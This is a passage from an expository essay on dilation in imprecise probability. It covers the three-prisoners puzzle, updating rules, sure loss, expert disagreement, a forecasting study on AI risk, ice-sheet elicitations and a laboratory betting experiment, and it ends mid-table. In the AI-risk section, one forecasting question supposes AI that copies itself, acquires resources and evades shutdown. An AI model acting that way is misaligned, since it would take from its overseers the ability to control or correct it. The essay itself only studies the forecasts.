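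But guessing at random breaks even on any yes-or-no question at even stakes, even when the guesser knows nothing about it, so breaking even doesn't show that 1/2 is the right probability. A harder test is to let the opponent choose sides. Before the message, the listener can safely offer him even odds on the fair coin. If she still offers them after a match, and he knows that r is 0.3, he will bet on tails and win 0.40 euros on average for each euro staked. Joyce's answer therefore seems better.

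### The three prisoners

Perhaps measure-by-measure conditioning causes dilation, and a different updating rule would avoid it. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) compare three rules on an old puzzle. Three prisoners await execution, and a governor has pardoned one of them at random. One prisoner asks the guard to name an unpardoned prisoner from the other two, Ben and Carl. He says the answer can't reveal anything about his own chances, since at least one of the others must die anyway. The guard answers truthfully.

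If Ben has the pardon, the guard must name Carl, and if Carl has it, the guard must name Ben. If the asker has it, the guard can name either. Let d be the probability that he names Ben in that case. Nobody knows d, so it can be anything from 0 to 1.

The guard names Ben if Carl has the pardon (probability 1/3), or if the asker has it and the guard chooses Ben (probability d/3). The probability that the asker has the pardon, given that the guard names Ben, is therefore

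(d/3) / (1/3 + d/3) = d / (1 + d).

If the guard names Carl, the same reasoning gives (1 − d) / (2 − d).

| | d = 0 | d = 1/2 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker's chance if the guard names Ben | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Asker's chance if the guard names Carl | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

Measure-by-measure conditioning thus widens the asker's chance from exactly 1/3 to a range of 0–1/2, whoever the guard names, which is strict dilation. The common answer of 1/3 assumes that the guard has no preference between Ben and Carl, and nothing in the story supports that assumption.

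The statistician Arthur Dempster published a different rule in 1967. Under Dempster's rule, the upper probability of A after E is

(largest P(A and E)) / (largest P(E)),

and the lower probability of A is 1 minus the upper probability of "not A". The largest probability that the asker has the pardon and the guard names Ben is 1/3, when d is 1. The largest probability that the guard names Ben is 2/3, also when d is 1. The upper probability of a pardon for the asker is therefore 1/2. The upper probability that he has no pardon is 1/3 divided by 2/3, also 1/2, so the lower probability of a pardon is 1/2 as well. The rule gives exactly 1/2, and by symmetry it gives 1/2 if the guard names Carl.

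Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the geometric rule in 1977 as an alternative to Dempster's. It uses the smallest values instead, so that the lower probability of A after E is

(smallest P(A and E)) / (smallest P(E)),

and the upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability of "not A". If d is 0, the guard never names Ben when the asker has the pardon, so the lower probability of a pardon is 0 divided by 1/3, or 0. The lower probability of no pardon is 1/3 divided by 1/3, or 1, which makes the upper probability of a pardon 0 too. The asker should now be certain that he will die, and he would reach the same conclusion if the guard named Carl.

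Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, explain how the three rules are related for Choquet capacities of order 2, a broad class of sets that includes contamination and total-variation sets. For these sets, all three rules apply Bayes' rule to each measure, but Dempster's rule first keeps only the measures that made the finding most probable, and the geometric rule keeps only those that made it least probable. Dempster's rule is therefore a form of the maximum-likelihood updating described in the previous section.

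This explains what goes wrong in the prisoner example. When the guard names Ben, someone who uses Dempster's rule keeps only d = 1, as if the guard would always name Ben when he had a choice. When the guard names Carl, she keeps only d = 0, as if he would always name Carl. Each assumption is possible, but they can't both be true of the same guard. Someone who uses the geometric rule makes the opposite assumptions, which conflict in the same way.

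### Sure loss

A rule that raises a probability of 1/3 to the same higher number whatever the guard says exposes its user to a sure loss. She will accept a series of bets that each look favourable at the time but together lose money in every outcome.

Suppose a bystander uses Dempster's rule. Before the guard speaks, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the asker has no pardon, so she is happy to pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if he has none. After the guard names someone, she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the asker has the pardon, so she is happy to pay 0.45 for a bet that pays 1 if he does. She has spent 1.05 on two bets, exactly one of which will pay 1. She loses 0.05 whoever has the pardon and whoever the guard named.

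The geometric rule is worse because it leads the bystander into a sure loss. She would first pay 0.30 for a bet that the asker has the pardon, which she thinks is worth 1/3. Afterwards she would pay 0.95 for a bet that he doesn't, which she then considers certain to pay. She spends 1.25 in total and gets back 1 whether or not he has the pardon.

Gong and Meng show that the same kind of trap exists whenever a rule puts the new range wholly above the old one after every finding, or wholly below it after every finding. One can always choose two prices in the gap between the ranges, as with 0.40 and 0.45 in the case of Dempster's rule. (A price of 0.60 for the bet against a pardon corresponds to a probability of 0.40 for a pardon.)

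They also prove that measure-by-measure conditioning avoids this. A measure that gives an event its old lower probability has updated values that average to that same number, so after at least one finding its value is no higher. The new lower probability after that finding can't be higher either, so the lower probability can't rise after every finding. By the same reasoning, the upper probability can't fall after every finding. Some authors, including Walley, regard measure-by-measure conditioning as the only coherent rule for this reason.

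How much sure loss matters depends on what a range represents. Gong and Meng say that if the bounds are the prices at which someone will bet, sure loss is unacceptable, while dilation only keeps them from making some bets. For instance, the bystander would decline to pay 0.45 for a bet on the asker's pardon if her range for it were 0–1/2. If the range is an estimate of some true probability, like a confidence interval, dilation is more troubling than sure loss because the aim is usually a narrower estimate. An analyst who hopes to narrow a risk estimate uses ranges in this second way. But she should not prefer Dempster's answer for its precision, since that answer comes from an assumption about the guard that she would reverse if he named the other prisoner.

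Many researchers who use Dempster's rule in artificial intelligence would not accept that its results are bounds on probabilities. Augustin and Schollmeyer cite Glenn Shafer, who developed Dempster's ideas into a theory of evidence and warned in 1990 against treating its numbers as bounds on true probabilities. These researchers treat the theory as a separate way of calculating with uncertainty, so the betting argument applies to them only if they also use the results to set betting prices.

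### What the other rules do with matching coins

Neither Dempster's rule nor the geometric rule removes the dilation from the mystery coin puzzle, if we apply them as rules for discarding measures. Every value of r gives a match the same probability, exactly 1/2, so both rules keep the whole set of measures, and the fair coin's probability range widens as before.

Dempster's rule does make a difference in a variant by the statistician Andrew Gelman, which Gong and Meng discuss. The world's best boxer fights the world's best wrestler, and nobody knows who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Unlike in the mystery coin puzzle, the set of probabilities allows any connection between the coin and the fight, so the probability that the two results match in this way ranges from 0 to 1.

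| | Before | Measure-by-measure, after either message | Dempster's rule, after either message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin landed heads | 0.5 | 0–1 | 0.5 |
| Boxer won | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0.5 |

Dempster's rule keeps the coin at 1/2, as White would want, but it also gives the boxer exactly 1/2 whether the witness reports a match or a mismatch. If a person knows she will reach 1/2 either way, it's hard to see why she didn't start there. The rule gets this result by keeping only the measures under which the reported outcome was certain. After a report of a match, it treats the coin as if it had decided the fight.

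Gong and Meng think 1/2 can be the right answer, depending on what the witness means. He might have seen both events and noticed that the results happened to agree, in which case Gong and Meng favour the wide range. Or he might know that the coin determines the winner, so that heads always means a win for the boxer, and the boxer's chance is 1/2 because the coin's is. The witness has then described how the world works, and a match and a mismatch are no longer two possible findings from one partition. Researchers call this kind of update revision, as opposed to focusing, which applies existing knowledge to a particular case.

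Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-Like Belief Change*, find a related conflict with the standard axioms for revising beliefs. Together, two of these axioms require a person who learns something consistent with her beliefs to simply add it to them and draw the consequences. Both axioms hold for ordinary logic and for precise conditional probabilities. Coussement and colleagues show that the axioms can fail for more general models, and attribute the failure to a loss of precision associated with dilation. In the boxer's case, a match was consistent with everything the listener believed, and simply adding it would have left the coin at 1/2, but she loses that estimate when she conditions on the match.

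### When Dempster's rule dilates too

Dempster's rule can itself produce dilation. In a made-up election poll from Gong and Meng, 40 per cent of voters name both their candidate and their party, 20 per cent name only a candidate, 20 per cent only a party, and 20 per cent neither. The answers given are evenly split, and nothing indicates what the missing answers would have been, so support for one candidate, Clinton, could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent. The table shows the range for a voter's support once we know which party he identifies with, and this range is the same for either party.

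| Rule | Before | After learning the party |
|---|---|---|
| Measure-by-measure | 0.30–0.70 | 0.17–0.83 |
| Dempster's | 0.30–0.70 | 0.29–0.71 |
| Geometric | 0.30–0.70 | 0.33–0.67 |

Dempster's rule widens the range slightly and the geometric rule narrows it. Gong and Meng prove that, for Choquet capacities of order 2 and two possible findings, whenever one rule dilates an event, the other narrows the event's range whichever finding occurs. Measure-by-measure conditioning always gives a range at least as wide as either rule's, so it dilates whenever either does.

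None of the three rules can both narrow a starting range of 0–1, which represents complete ignorance, and avoid sure loss in every case. For the same class of sets, an event that starts with this range keeps it under measure-by-measure conditioning, however strong the evidence, provided that the lower probability of the finding is above 0. The geometric rule has the same defect. Dempster's rule can narrow the range, as it does with the boxer, but it can lead to a sure loss.

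A dilated range can still be enough for a decision. Suppose the guard has named Ben, and the asker may now exchange fates with Carl. The asker's chance of having the pardon is d / (1 + d), which is at most 1/2, and Carl's is 1 / (1 + d), which is at least 1/2. Whatever the guard's habits, the exchange can't reduce the asker's chance of survival, and it increases that chance unless d is exactly 1. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant should switch doors after the host has opened one with no prize behind it.

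### Compromise rules and sets of higher order

In their reply to Gong and Meng, Augustin and Schollmeyer suggest a compromise between Dempster's rule and measure-by-measure conditioning. The compromise, which they credit to the statistician Marco Cattaneo, keeps every measure that gave the finding at least some fraction α of the largest probability any measure gave it. With α = 0 it is measure-by-measure conditioning, and with α = 1 it is Dempster's rule, which keeps only the measures that made the finding most probable. Any α above 0 allows learning from complete ignorance, but these rules do not meet Walley's standard of coherence.

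In the prisoner example, the guard names Ben with probability (1 + d)/3, which is at most 2/3. If he names Ben, the compromise rule therefore keeps the values of d that are at least 2α − 1.

| α | Values of d kept if the guard names Ben | Asker's chance, whoever the guard names |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0–1 | 0–0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2–1 | 0.17–0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.5–1 | 0.33–0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.8–1 | 0.44–0.50 |
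| 1 | 1 only | 0.50 |

For α up to 0.75, the new range for the asker's chance contains 1/3 and extends beyond it, so the chance dilates, though less and less as α rises. For α above 0.75, the whole range lies above 1/3 whichever prisoner the guard names, and the user faces a sure loss. In this example, no value of α avoids both dilation and sure loss.

Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, keep all the measures and add a second set to represent a person's confidence in them. Each member of the second set is a probability function over the measures in the first. A third set can represent confidence in the members of the second, and so on. After an observation, each higher-order function gives more weight to the measures that made the observation more probable.

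They apply this to a version of the fair coin and mystery coin example in which the person sees the fair coin land heads and asks whether the mystery coin matches it. The probability of a match was 1/2 under every ordinary measure. It is now r, the mystery coin's probability of heads, so it dilates to the range 0–1. A second-order function spreads its weight over the possible values of r, and its probability for a match is the weighted average of those values. The average is 1 only if all the weight is on r = 1, and 0 only if all of it is on r = 0. So only one second-order function gives each extreme answer, but infinitely many give each answer in between.

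Hibshman and Weninger say that this lessens dilation without removing it. The second-order functions still cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so anyone who reports only the lower and upper probabilities will see no improvement. The proposal helps only those who also report how the functions are distributed within the range. For an infinite set, that requires some way of measuring what share of the functions lies in each part of the range.

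They conjecture that, as one adds layers, almost all the highest-order functions come to spread weight evenly over the original measures. They have not proved this, but simulations with finite sets support it. If they are right, almost all these functions would assign a probability of 1/2 to a match both before and after the toss, and dilation would effectively disappear at the highest orders. An even spread over r also gives the mystery coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, which White reached directly from the principle of indifference.

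## Expert estimates that spread apart as evidence arrives

In the mystery coin and three prisoners examples, one person holds a set of probabilities. Dilation can also affect a group of people who each hold a single probability, like the experts in the first section who disagreed about near-miss reports.

Suppose that a laboratory worker catches a dangerous pathogen, and doctors isolate her before she infects anyone. A microbiologist would take this near miss as a sign that escapes are frequent, while an emergency planner would take it as a sign that the safeguards work once a pathogen is out. Let E be the finding that the laboratory has such a near miss next year. Both experts now put P(C) at 0.1, an invented figure.

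The microbiologist gives a near miss a probability of 0.6 if the catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it is not. Her P(E) is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24, and a near miss would raise her P(C) from 0.1 to 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25. The planner uses 0.2 if the catastrophe is coming and 0.6 if it is not, because he expects more near misses where staff notice escapes and deal with them. His P(E) is 0.56, and a near miss would lower his P(C) from 0.1 to 0.02 / 0.56, or about 0.036. If the year passes without a near miss, her P(C) falls to about 0.053 and his rises to about 0.182.

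The shared estimate of 0.1 thus widens to 0.036–0.25 after a near miss and to 0.053–0.182 after a quiet year, which is strict dilation. The table shows one way the experts' opinions about the two stages could produce these figures.

| | Microbiologist: P(A) | P(B given A) | P(C) | Planner: P(A) | P(B given A) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
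| After a near miss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.089 | 0.036 |
| After a quiet year | 0.105 | 0.50 | 0.053 | 0.40 | 0.455 | 0.182 |

The microbiologist changes her mind only about the first stage, and the planner only about the second. After a near miss, the range for P(A) moves from 0.2–0.4 to 0.4–0.5, which does not contain the old range. After a quiet year, the range for P(B given A) narrows from 0.25–0.5 to 0.455–0.5. An analyst who checked each factor separately would find no dilation in either, although their product dilates.

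### What an average of the experts hides

A group that publishes only the average of its members' opinions would miss this disagreement. The equal-weight average of the two probability functions gives a near miss a probability of (0.24 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.40, and a near miss followed by the catastrophe a probability of (0.06 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.04. Conditioning the average on a near miss therefore gives P(C) = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.1, and conditioning it on a quiet year gives 0.06 / 0.60, also 0.1. Under the averaged function, near misses are irrelevant to the catastrophe, although both experts think they are highly relevant.

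The group could instead let each expert update and then average the results. Its estimate would be 0.143 after a near miss and 0.117 after a quiet year, so it would go up either way. This exposes the group to a sure loss of the kind that Dempster's rule can cause. Today it would sell for 0.105 a bet that pays 1 if the catastrophe occurs, and next year it would buy it back for 0.115.

The two procedures differ because conditioning the average changes the experts' weights. The planner thought a near miss more than twice as likely as the microbiologist did, so after one occurs his opinion counts for 70 per cent and hers for 30. Averaging their updated estimates with equal weights ignores how well each of them predicted the finding.

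Forecasters sometimes combine two experts' opinions by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. In this example, that method avoids the sure loss. Both experts start with odds of 1/9 on C. After a near miss their odds are 1/3 and 1/27, which combine to 1/9, and after a quiet year they are 1/18 and 2/9, which also combine to 1/9. But the combined estimate is again 0.1 throughout, so anyone who sees only that figure will think near misses don't matter.

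### Distention and polarization

The near-miss experts' probabilities for the catastrophe move apart, but their overall disagreement may not grow. Stewart and Nielsen measure overall disagreement by d, the largest gap between the probabilities that any two measures assign to the same event. Distention occurs when d grows after every possible finding.

Among the events that can be defined from the near miss and the catastrophe, the two experts disagree most about the event that both occur or neither does. The microbiologist gives it 0.06 + 0.72 = 0.78, and the planner gives it 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.38, so the distance between them is 0.40. After a near miss, only the catastrophe remains in dispute, and the distance falls to 0.25 − 0.036, or about 0.21. After a quiet year it falls to 0.13. Either finding dilates C but brings the experts closer together overall, because it settles their large disagreement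 about whether a near miss would occur.

In the Stewart and Nielsen example mentioned in the first section, the overall distance grows after either finding, but no event dilates. So neither dilation nor distention implies the other, though they can occur together. In another of their examples, two people give an event probabilities of 0.21 and 0.31. The range widens to about 0.03–0.33 after one finding and about 0.03–0.48 after the other, while the overall distance grows from 0.29 to about 0.30 and 0.46, respectively.

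Distention needs at least four possibilities. With three or fewer, any partition into two or more findings includes a finding that leaves only one possibility open, and everyone agrees completely if that finding occurs.

Whether estimates spread apart can also depend on how distance is measured. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability functions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. In the example of distention without dilation, d rises after either finding, but this divergence falls from 0.069 to 0.057 after one and to 0.035 after the other. Stewart and Nielsen point this out and advise against drawing general lessons from any one measure.

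Distention grew out of work on polarization, in which shared evidence drives two people further apart. A finding polarizes two people locally, about a given event, if it lowers the lower of their two probabilities for that event and raises the higher one. It polarizes them globally if it increases d. Dilation resembles local polarization and distention resembles global polarization, but a single finding is enough for polarization.

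If a finite partition dilates an event for two people, at least one of its findings must cause local polarization about that event. After each finding, dilation puts one person below the old range and the other above it. If the person who started lower ended up above the old range every time, her updated values could not average to her starting value. So after at least one finding, she must end up below the range and the other person above it.

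When a set of probabilities represents a group, Stewart and Nielsen find dilation and distention less surprising, because people often disagree more after seeing the same evidence. But they warn that if a group can act only when its members nearly agree, someone who wants to block a decision could choose an experiment that will push the members' probabilities further apart whatever the result.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

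Testing whether real experts dilate requires knowing what each would conclude after every possible answer to a question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collected forecasts of this kind in April and May 2023 and published them in 2024. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

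The 22 participants estimated the probability that artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were "concerned" domain experts and eleven were "sceptics". Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in moderated calls, and looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most.

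The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, so the gap narrowed, but not mainly because of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to recent advances. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their remaining disagreement.

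For each crux, participants also forecast the catastrophe assuming the answer was yes. The researchers worked out the forecast for "no" from the rule about averages. For example, a participant with the alias Riley started at 30 per cent, gave one question a 20 per cent chance of a yes, and would have gone down to 15 per cent after a yes. Her forecast after a no must be (30 − 0.2 × 15) / 0.8, or about 33.8 per cent.

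The table gives the medians for five of the questions. The gap between the groups' medians at the start was 24.9 percentage points.

| Question | Concerned: if yes / if no | Sceptics: if yes / if no | Gap: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.1% | 24.0 / 22.7 |
| Two major powers declare war on each other by 2030 | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 39.8 / 18.8 |
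| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates by 2030 | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5.9 / 32.3 |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 26% / 19.8% | 0.5% / 0.1% | 25.5 / 19.7 |
| Question on cyberattacks by 2030 | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20.9 / 20.9 |

Rosenberg and colleagues report such medians for 37 questions, and on each of them at least one answer, yes or no, leaves the gap at 24.9 points or less. The same holds if the gap is measured as a ratio, because the concerned group's median started at 250 times the sceptics' median and a yes answer would not increase that ratio on any of the questions.

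The medians are a rough guide because not everyone answered every question. One person who started at 25 per cent could not, without contradicting herself, fall to 21 per cent on every possible finding about cyberattacks, so the 21 per cent figures must partly reflect who answered that question or how people's estimates had changed by then.

Arithmetic alone nearly guarantees the same result for any two people who start at 0.1 and 25 per cent. At least one answer must leave the concerned person at or below 25 per cent. After that answer, the gap can grow only if the sceptic's estimate falls, which it can do by at most 0.1 points, or overtakes hers by a wide margin. Dilation would require a more extreme reversal, in which one answer took the concerned person below 0.1 per cent and the sceptic above 25 per cent. The sceptic would have to give that answer a probability below 0.1 / 25, or 0.4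 per cent. The sceptics' median forecast stayed below 2 per cent after either answer to every question.

When the gap does widen, usually only one answer widens it. A war between major powers would increase the gap to 39.8 percentage points, but the concerned group's median probability for such a war was 11.5 per cent and the sceptics' was 2 per cent. This is the ordinary widening that follows an unexpected result. The more likely answer, that no such war occurs, would narrow the gap.

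### Expected convergence and divergence

Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a convergent crux if they expect two people to disagree less after learning the answer, and a divergent crux if they expect them to disagree more. By their measure, the question about dangerous AI capabilities was the best convergent crux. Learning its answer would remove about 5 per cent of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

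That pair had the aliases Blake and Yael. If evaluators found the capabilities, Blake's estimate would rise from 0.20 to 0.22 per cent and Yael's from 22.9 to 30.5 per cent, widening the gap from 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points. If they did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 per cent and Blake's would hardly move, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

Yael gave a yes a probability of 31.5 per cent, which leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points, because no one with a single probability can expect her own estimate to fall. Blake gave a yes only 15 per cent, which makes the expected gap 20.9 points. The researchers combined the two probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gave about 22 per cent, so they too expected the gap to shrink. The gap is expected to shrink because Yael and Blake disagree about how likely a yes is.

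The same applies in reverse to the question about AI safety researchers, the strongest divergent crux. Riley thought a yes had a 20 per cent chance, and a sceptic called Claire thought it had a 1 per cent chance. Claire's estimate was close to zero whatever the answer, and the gap between the two would be 15 points after a yes and 33.8 after a no. Expected disagreement rises because the combined probability of a yes is only about 5 per cent. But a yes would halve the current gap, so a divergent crux need not involve dilation.

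According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who disagree a lot probably won't find a single question that greatly reduces their expected disagreement, since they would already disagree less if one existed. Several answers together might bring the participants closer to agreement, but they did not say what they would conclude from such a combination.

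### Opposite readings within the groups

The study's best candidate for dilation is the question about economic growth. Ten participants thought that growth above 15 per cent would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some argued that such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI. Others took it as evidence that dangerous AI was coming. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority expecting lower risk. Yet the group's median forecast, which does not reflect this split, is higher with such growth (26 per cent) than without it (19.8 per cent).

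The range for any two members of that group would dilate if they started from the same estimate and growth would raise one's estimate but lower the other's. Suppose, using invented figures, that both start at 25 per cent and give such growth a probability of 0.43, the group's median. If growth would move one to 30 per cent and the other to 20, its absence must move them to about 21 and 29 respectively, so their estimates spread apart whether or not growth occurs.

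Some concerned participants also disagreed about the question on dangerous capabilities, as the microbiologist and the planner do about the near miss. Xander would have raised his estimate by 10 points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe would have been a little less worried, because a finding like this by 2030 would show that the evaluators were doing their job well. Several others thought the two considerations might cancel out.

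Experts can also interpret a conditional forecast in different ways. Strict new regulations might reduce the risk, but their adoption might also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough to force governments to act. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took such indirect evidence into account. If one expert considers only the direct effect and another also considers the indirect evidence, they may appear to disagree about the evidence when they are answering different questions.

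The study therefore offers no sign of dilation between the groups, but it does give good reason to expect dilation between some members of the concerned group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data package contains every participant's conditional forecasts, so a reader could check each pair. But most of the questions run until 2030, and only then can anyone compare how the participants actually update with how they said they would. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a journal version of the study, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

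### A group's spread and one person's set

The range from 0.1 to 25 per cent describes a disagreement between two people rather than one person's indecision. The median sceptic was at 0.1 per cent and the median concerned participant at 25 per cent, and neither regarded the other's figure as compatible with the evidence. If a set containing both opinions dilated, neither person would experience that widening.

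An official who consults both groups may include every participant's opinion in her own set. This is reasonable if she can't tell whose judgement is better, but it doesn't follow from the study that she must. She might trust the superforecasters for their records, or the domain experts for their knowledge, and exclude some opinions or give them less weight. If she combines the opinions into a single weighted average, her estimate can't dilate, but she may overlook a disagreement about the evidence, as the group with the near-miss experts did.

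The width of the range also depends on how the organizers chose the participants. They sought sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 per cent, and concerned experts whom they expected to put the probability of a catastrophe above 10 per cent. A random sample of forecasters would have produced a different range from the same evidence.

Members of a group can also learn from each other's opinions, but they may trust some people more than others. Of the questions that run only until 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would by then put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether the AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the researchers' question would not have changed their own estimates at all. An official who updates each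 participant's opinion separately should therefore account for whom that participant trusts, because a change of mind among the researchers is also evidence, and the two groups would interpret it differently.

### Ice sheets and sea-level rise

Surveys of ice sheet experts have recorded growing uncertainty. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*, asked glaciologists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100. Bamber and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked experts similar questions for two amounts of warming. Each study combined its experts' answers into a single distribution, giving more weight to those who did well on test questions.

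| | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 study | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2019 study, 2 °C of warming | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 2019 study, 5 °C of warming | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The 2013 figures don't separate 2 °C of warming from 5 °C, so the comparison is approximate. The 2019 results for 2 °C are close to those of 2013, but the upper tail is much longer at 5 °C. Bamber and colleagues concluded that experts had become more uncertain, largely because of doubts about how fast the ice might flow and break up.

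The percentiles describe one combined distribution, whereas lower and upper probabilities come from a set of distributions. A single distribution can spread out after some findings, but its variance (the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread) can't increase when averaged over all possible findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a glaciologist gives a 10 per cent probability to some mechanism of rapid ice loss. If it operates, the ice sheets will add either 0.3 or 1.7 metres to sea level, with equal probability. If it doesn't, they will add either 0.2 or 0.4 metres, also with equal probability. The standard deviation of her forecast is 0.32 metres.

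A field observation has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism operates and 0.1 if it does not. If the observation occurs, the mechanism's probability rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation rises to 0.61 metres. If it does not occur, the probability falls to about 0.01 and the standard deviation falls to 0.15 metres. The glaciologist may end up less certain, but the variance can't rise on average.

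Between the two elicitations, however, scientists had added a mechanism to their projections. Floating ice shelves hold back many Antarctic glaciers. If warming destroys a shelf, it may expose a cliff too tall to support its own weight. The cliff collapses, and if the ground slopes down inland, the retreat exposes a taller cliff behind it. Robert DeConto and David Pollard included this process in an ice-sheet model in *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise* (2016). They found that, with unabated emissions, Antarctica could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2500.

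A new hypothesis therefore seems to account for at least part of the longer tail. In 2013 the experts could not have listed a result from that model among the possible findings or said how they would respond to it. Some of them may have allowed for unknown processes, and for those experts the 2016 result was closer to an unexpected finding. The two studies did not survey the same panel before and after a single piece of evidence, so they can't show how much each cause contributed. But nothing in them suggests dilation. To establish dilation, one would need to know that the experts' range would also have widened if the models had shown the cliffs to be stable.

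Later work has weakened the case for rapid cliff collapse in this century. In *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability* (2019), Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 projections and found a most likely Antarctic contribution of 45 cm by 2100 under very high emissions. They also found that models could reproduce past sea-level changes without cliff collapse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had low confidence in projections of such processes in its 2021 assessment, but did not rule out a total sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions.

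Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability during the 21st century*, tested the hypothesis in three ice-sheet models. They removed the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier, one of the glaciers that most worry researchers, and no model produced a runaway collapse this century. When they forced the glacier to retreat into deeper water, the ice thinned and sped up, which slowed the collapse of the cliff. These results cover one region and one century, so the hypothesis remains open elsewhere and over longer periods.

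Scientists can agree on the direction in which such results should move their estimates but disagree about how far. A simulation in which an ice cliff stays stable is evidence against rapid sea-level rise, if it matters at all, and one in which the cliff collapses is evidence for it. The 2013 panel was similarly undecided about whether recent ice loss reflected a lasting trend or natural variability. An expert who suspects variability will give faster ice loss less weight, but she has no reason to be reassured by it, the way the planner is by a near miss.

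## Laboratory bets after a message that may be false

Surveys of experts seldom record what each person would conclude after every possible finding. In a laboratory, researchers can design messages that should all dilate the same probability and then see whether people pay less for a bet. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested this with Princeton undergraduates.

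In the main task, a computer draws a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours, say red and blue. The subject picks a colour and wins $20 if it matches the ball. Before she picks, the computer sends her a message naming the ball's colour, which may be true or false. To determine which, the computer draws a chip from a bag of 100. One chip colour makes the message true and the other makes it false, and the subject does not know how many of each the bag contains.

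This is the mystery coin puzzle in another form, with the urn as the fair coin and the bag as the mystery coin. If the message is true with probability r, the probability that the ball is red becomes r when the computer names red and 1 − r when it names blue.

### What the theory predicts

Suppose the subject thinks r could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and values a bet at its expected winnings. Before the message, a bet on either colour is worth 0.5 × $20 = $10. After either message, the probability of each colour ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If she follows maxmin expected utility, she now values a bet on either colour at 0.2 × $20 = $4. The value she places on either bet falls by $6 whichever colour the computer names. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer call this "all news is bad news".

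Someone who judges bets by their best case would raise her price to $16 after either message. Someone who is sure that r is 0.5 would keep her price at $10. Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same predictions here, because it keeps every value of r, as in the mystery coin puzzle.

A subject who judges by the worst case should also pay to avoid the message. If r lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the message lowers the value of the bet to $8. She would accept the message only if the prize rose to at least $25, since 0.4 × $25 = $10.

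The size of the fall should depend on how much she dislikes unknown odds. If she is as unsure about the bag as she is about an urn of unknown composition, her worst-case probability is the same for both. After a message, a bet on the 50/50 urn should then be worth no more to her than a bet on the unknown urn.

### How the subjects priced the bets

Each subject answered three questions about a 50/50 urn and three about an urn of unknown composition. For each kind of urn, she priced a bet without a message, priced another after a message, and chose between having a message and not having one. She priced a bet by marking the point on a list of sums from $0 to $20 at which she would rather take the money. The choice measured what the message was worth to her, because taking the message changed the prize by up to $5. She also had to click on the colour the computer had named, so she could not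 overlook it.

Every question used a new urn, and each question with a message also used a new bag. Shishkin and Ortoleva paid each subject $25 plus the winnings from one randomly selected question.

They ran the sessions in February 2019 with 91 students, and left out two who had preferred a bet with a $20 prize to a certain $20. They called a subject averse if she priced the unknown urn more than one step on the list below the 50/50 urn, seeking if she priced it more than one step above, and neutral otherwise. The median averse subject valued the unknown urn at $2.50 less than the 50/50 urn.

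The table shows how prices changed after a message. Some columns don't add up to 100 per cent because of rounding.

| | Averse (35 subjects) | Neutral (37) | Seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50/50 urn:** same price | 57% | 68% | 29% |
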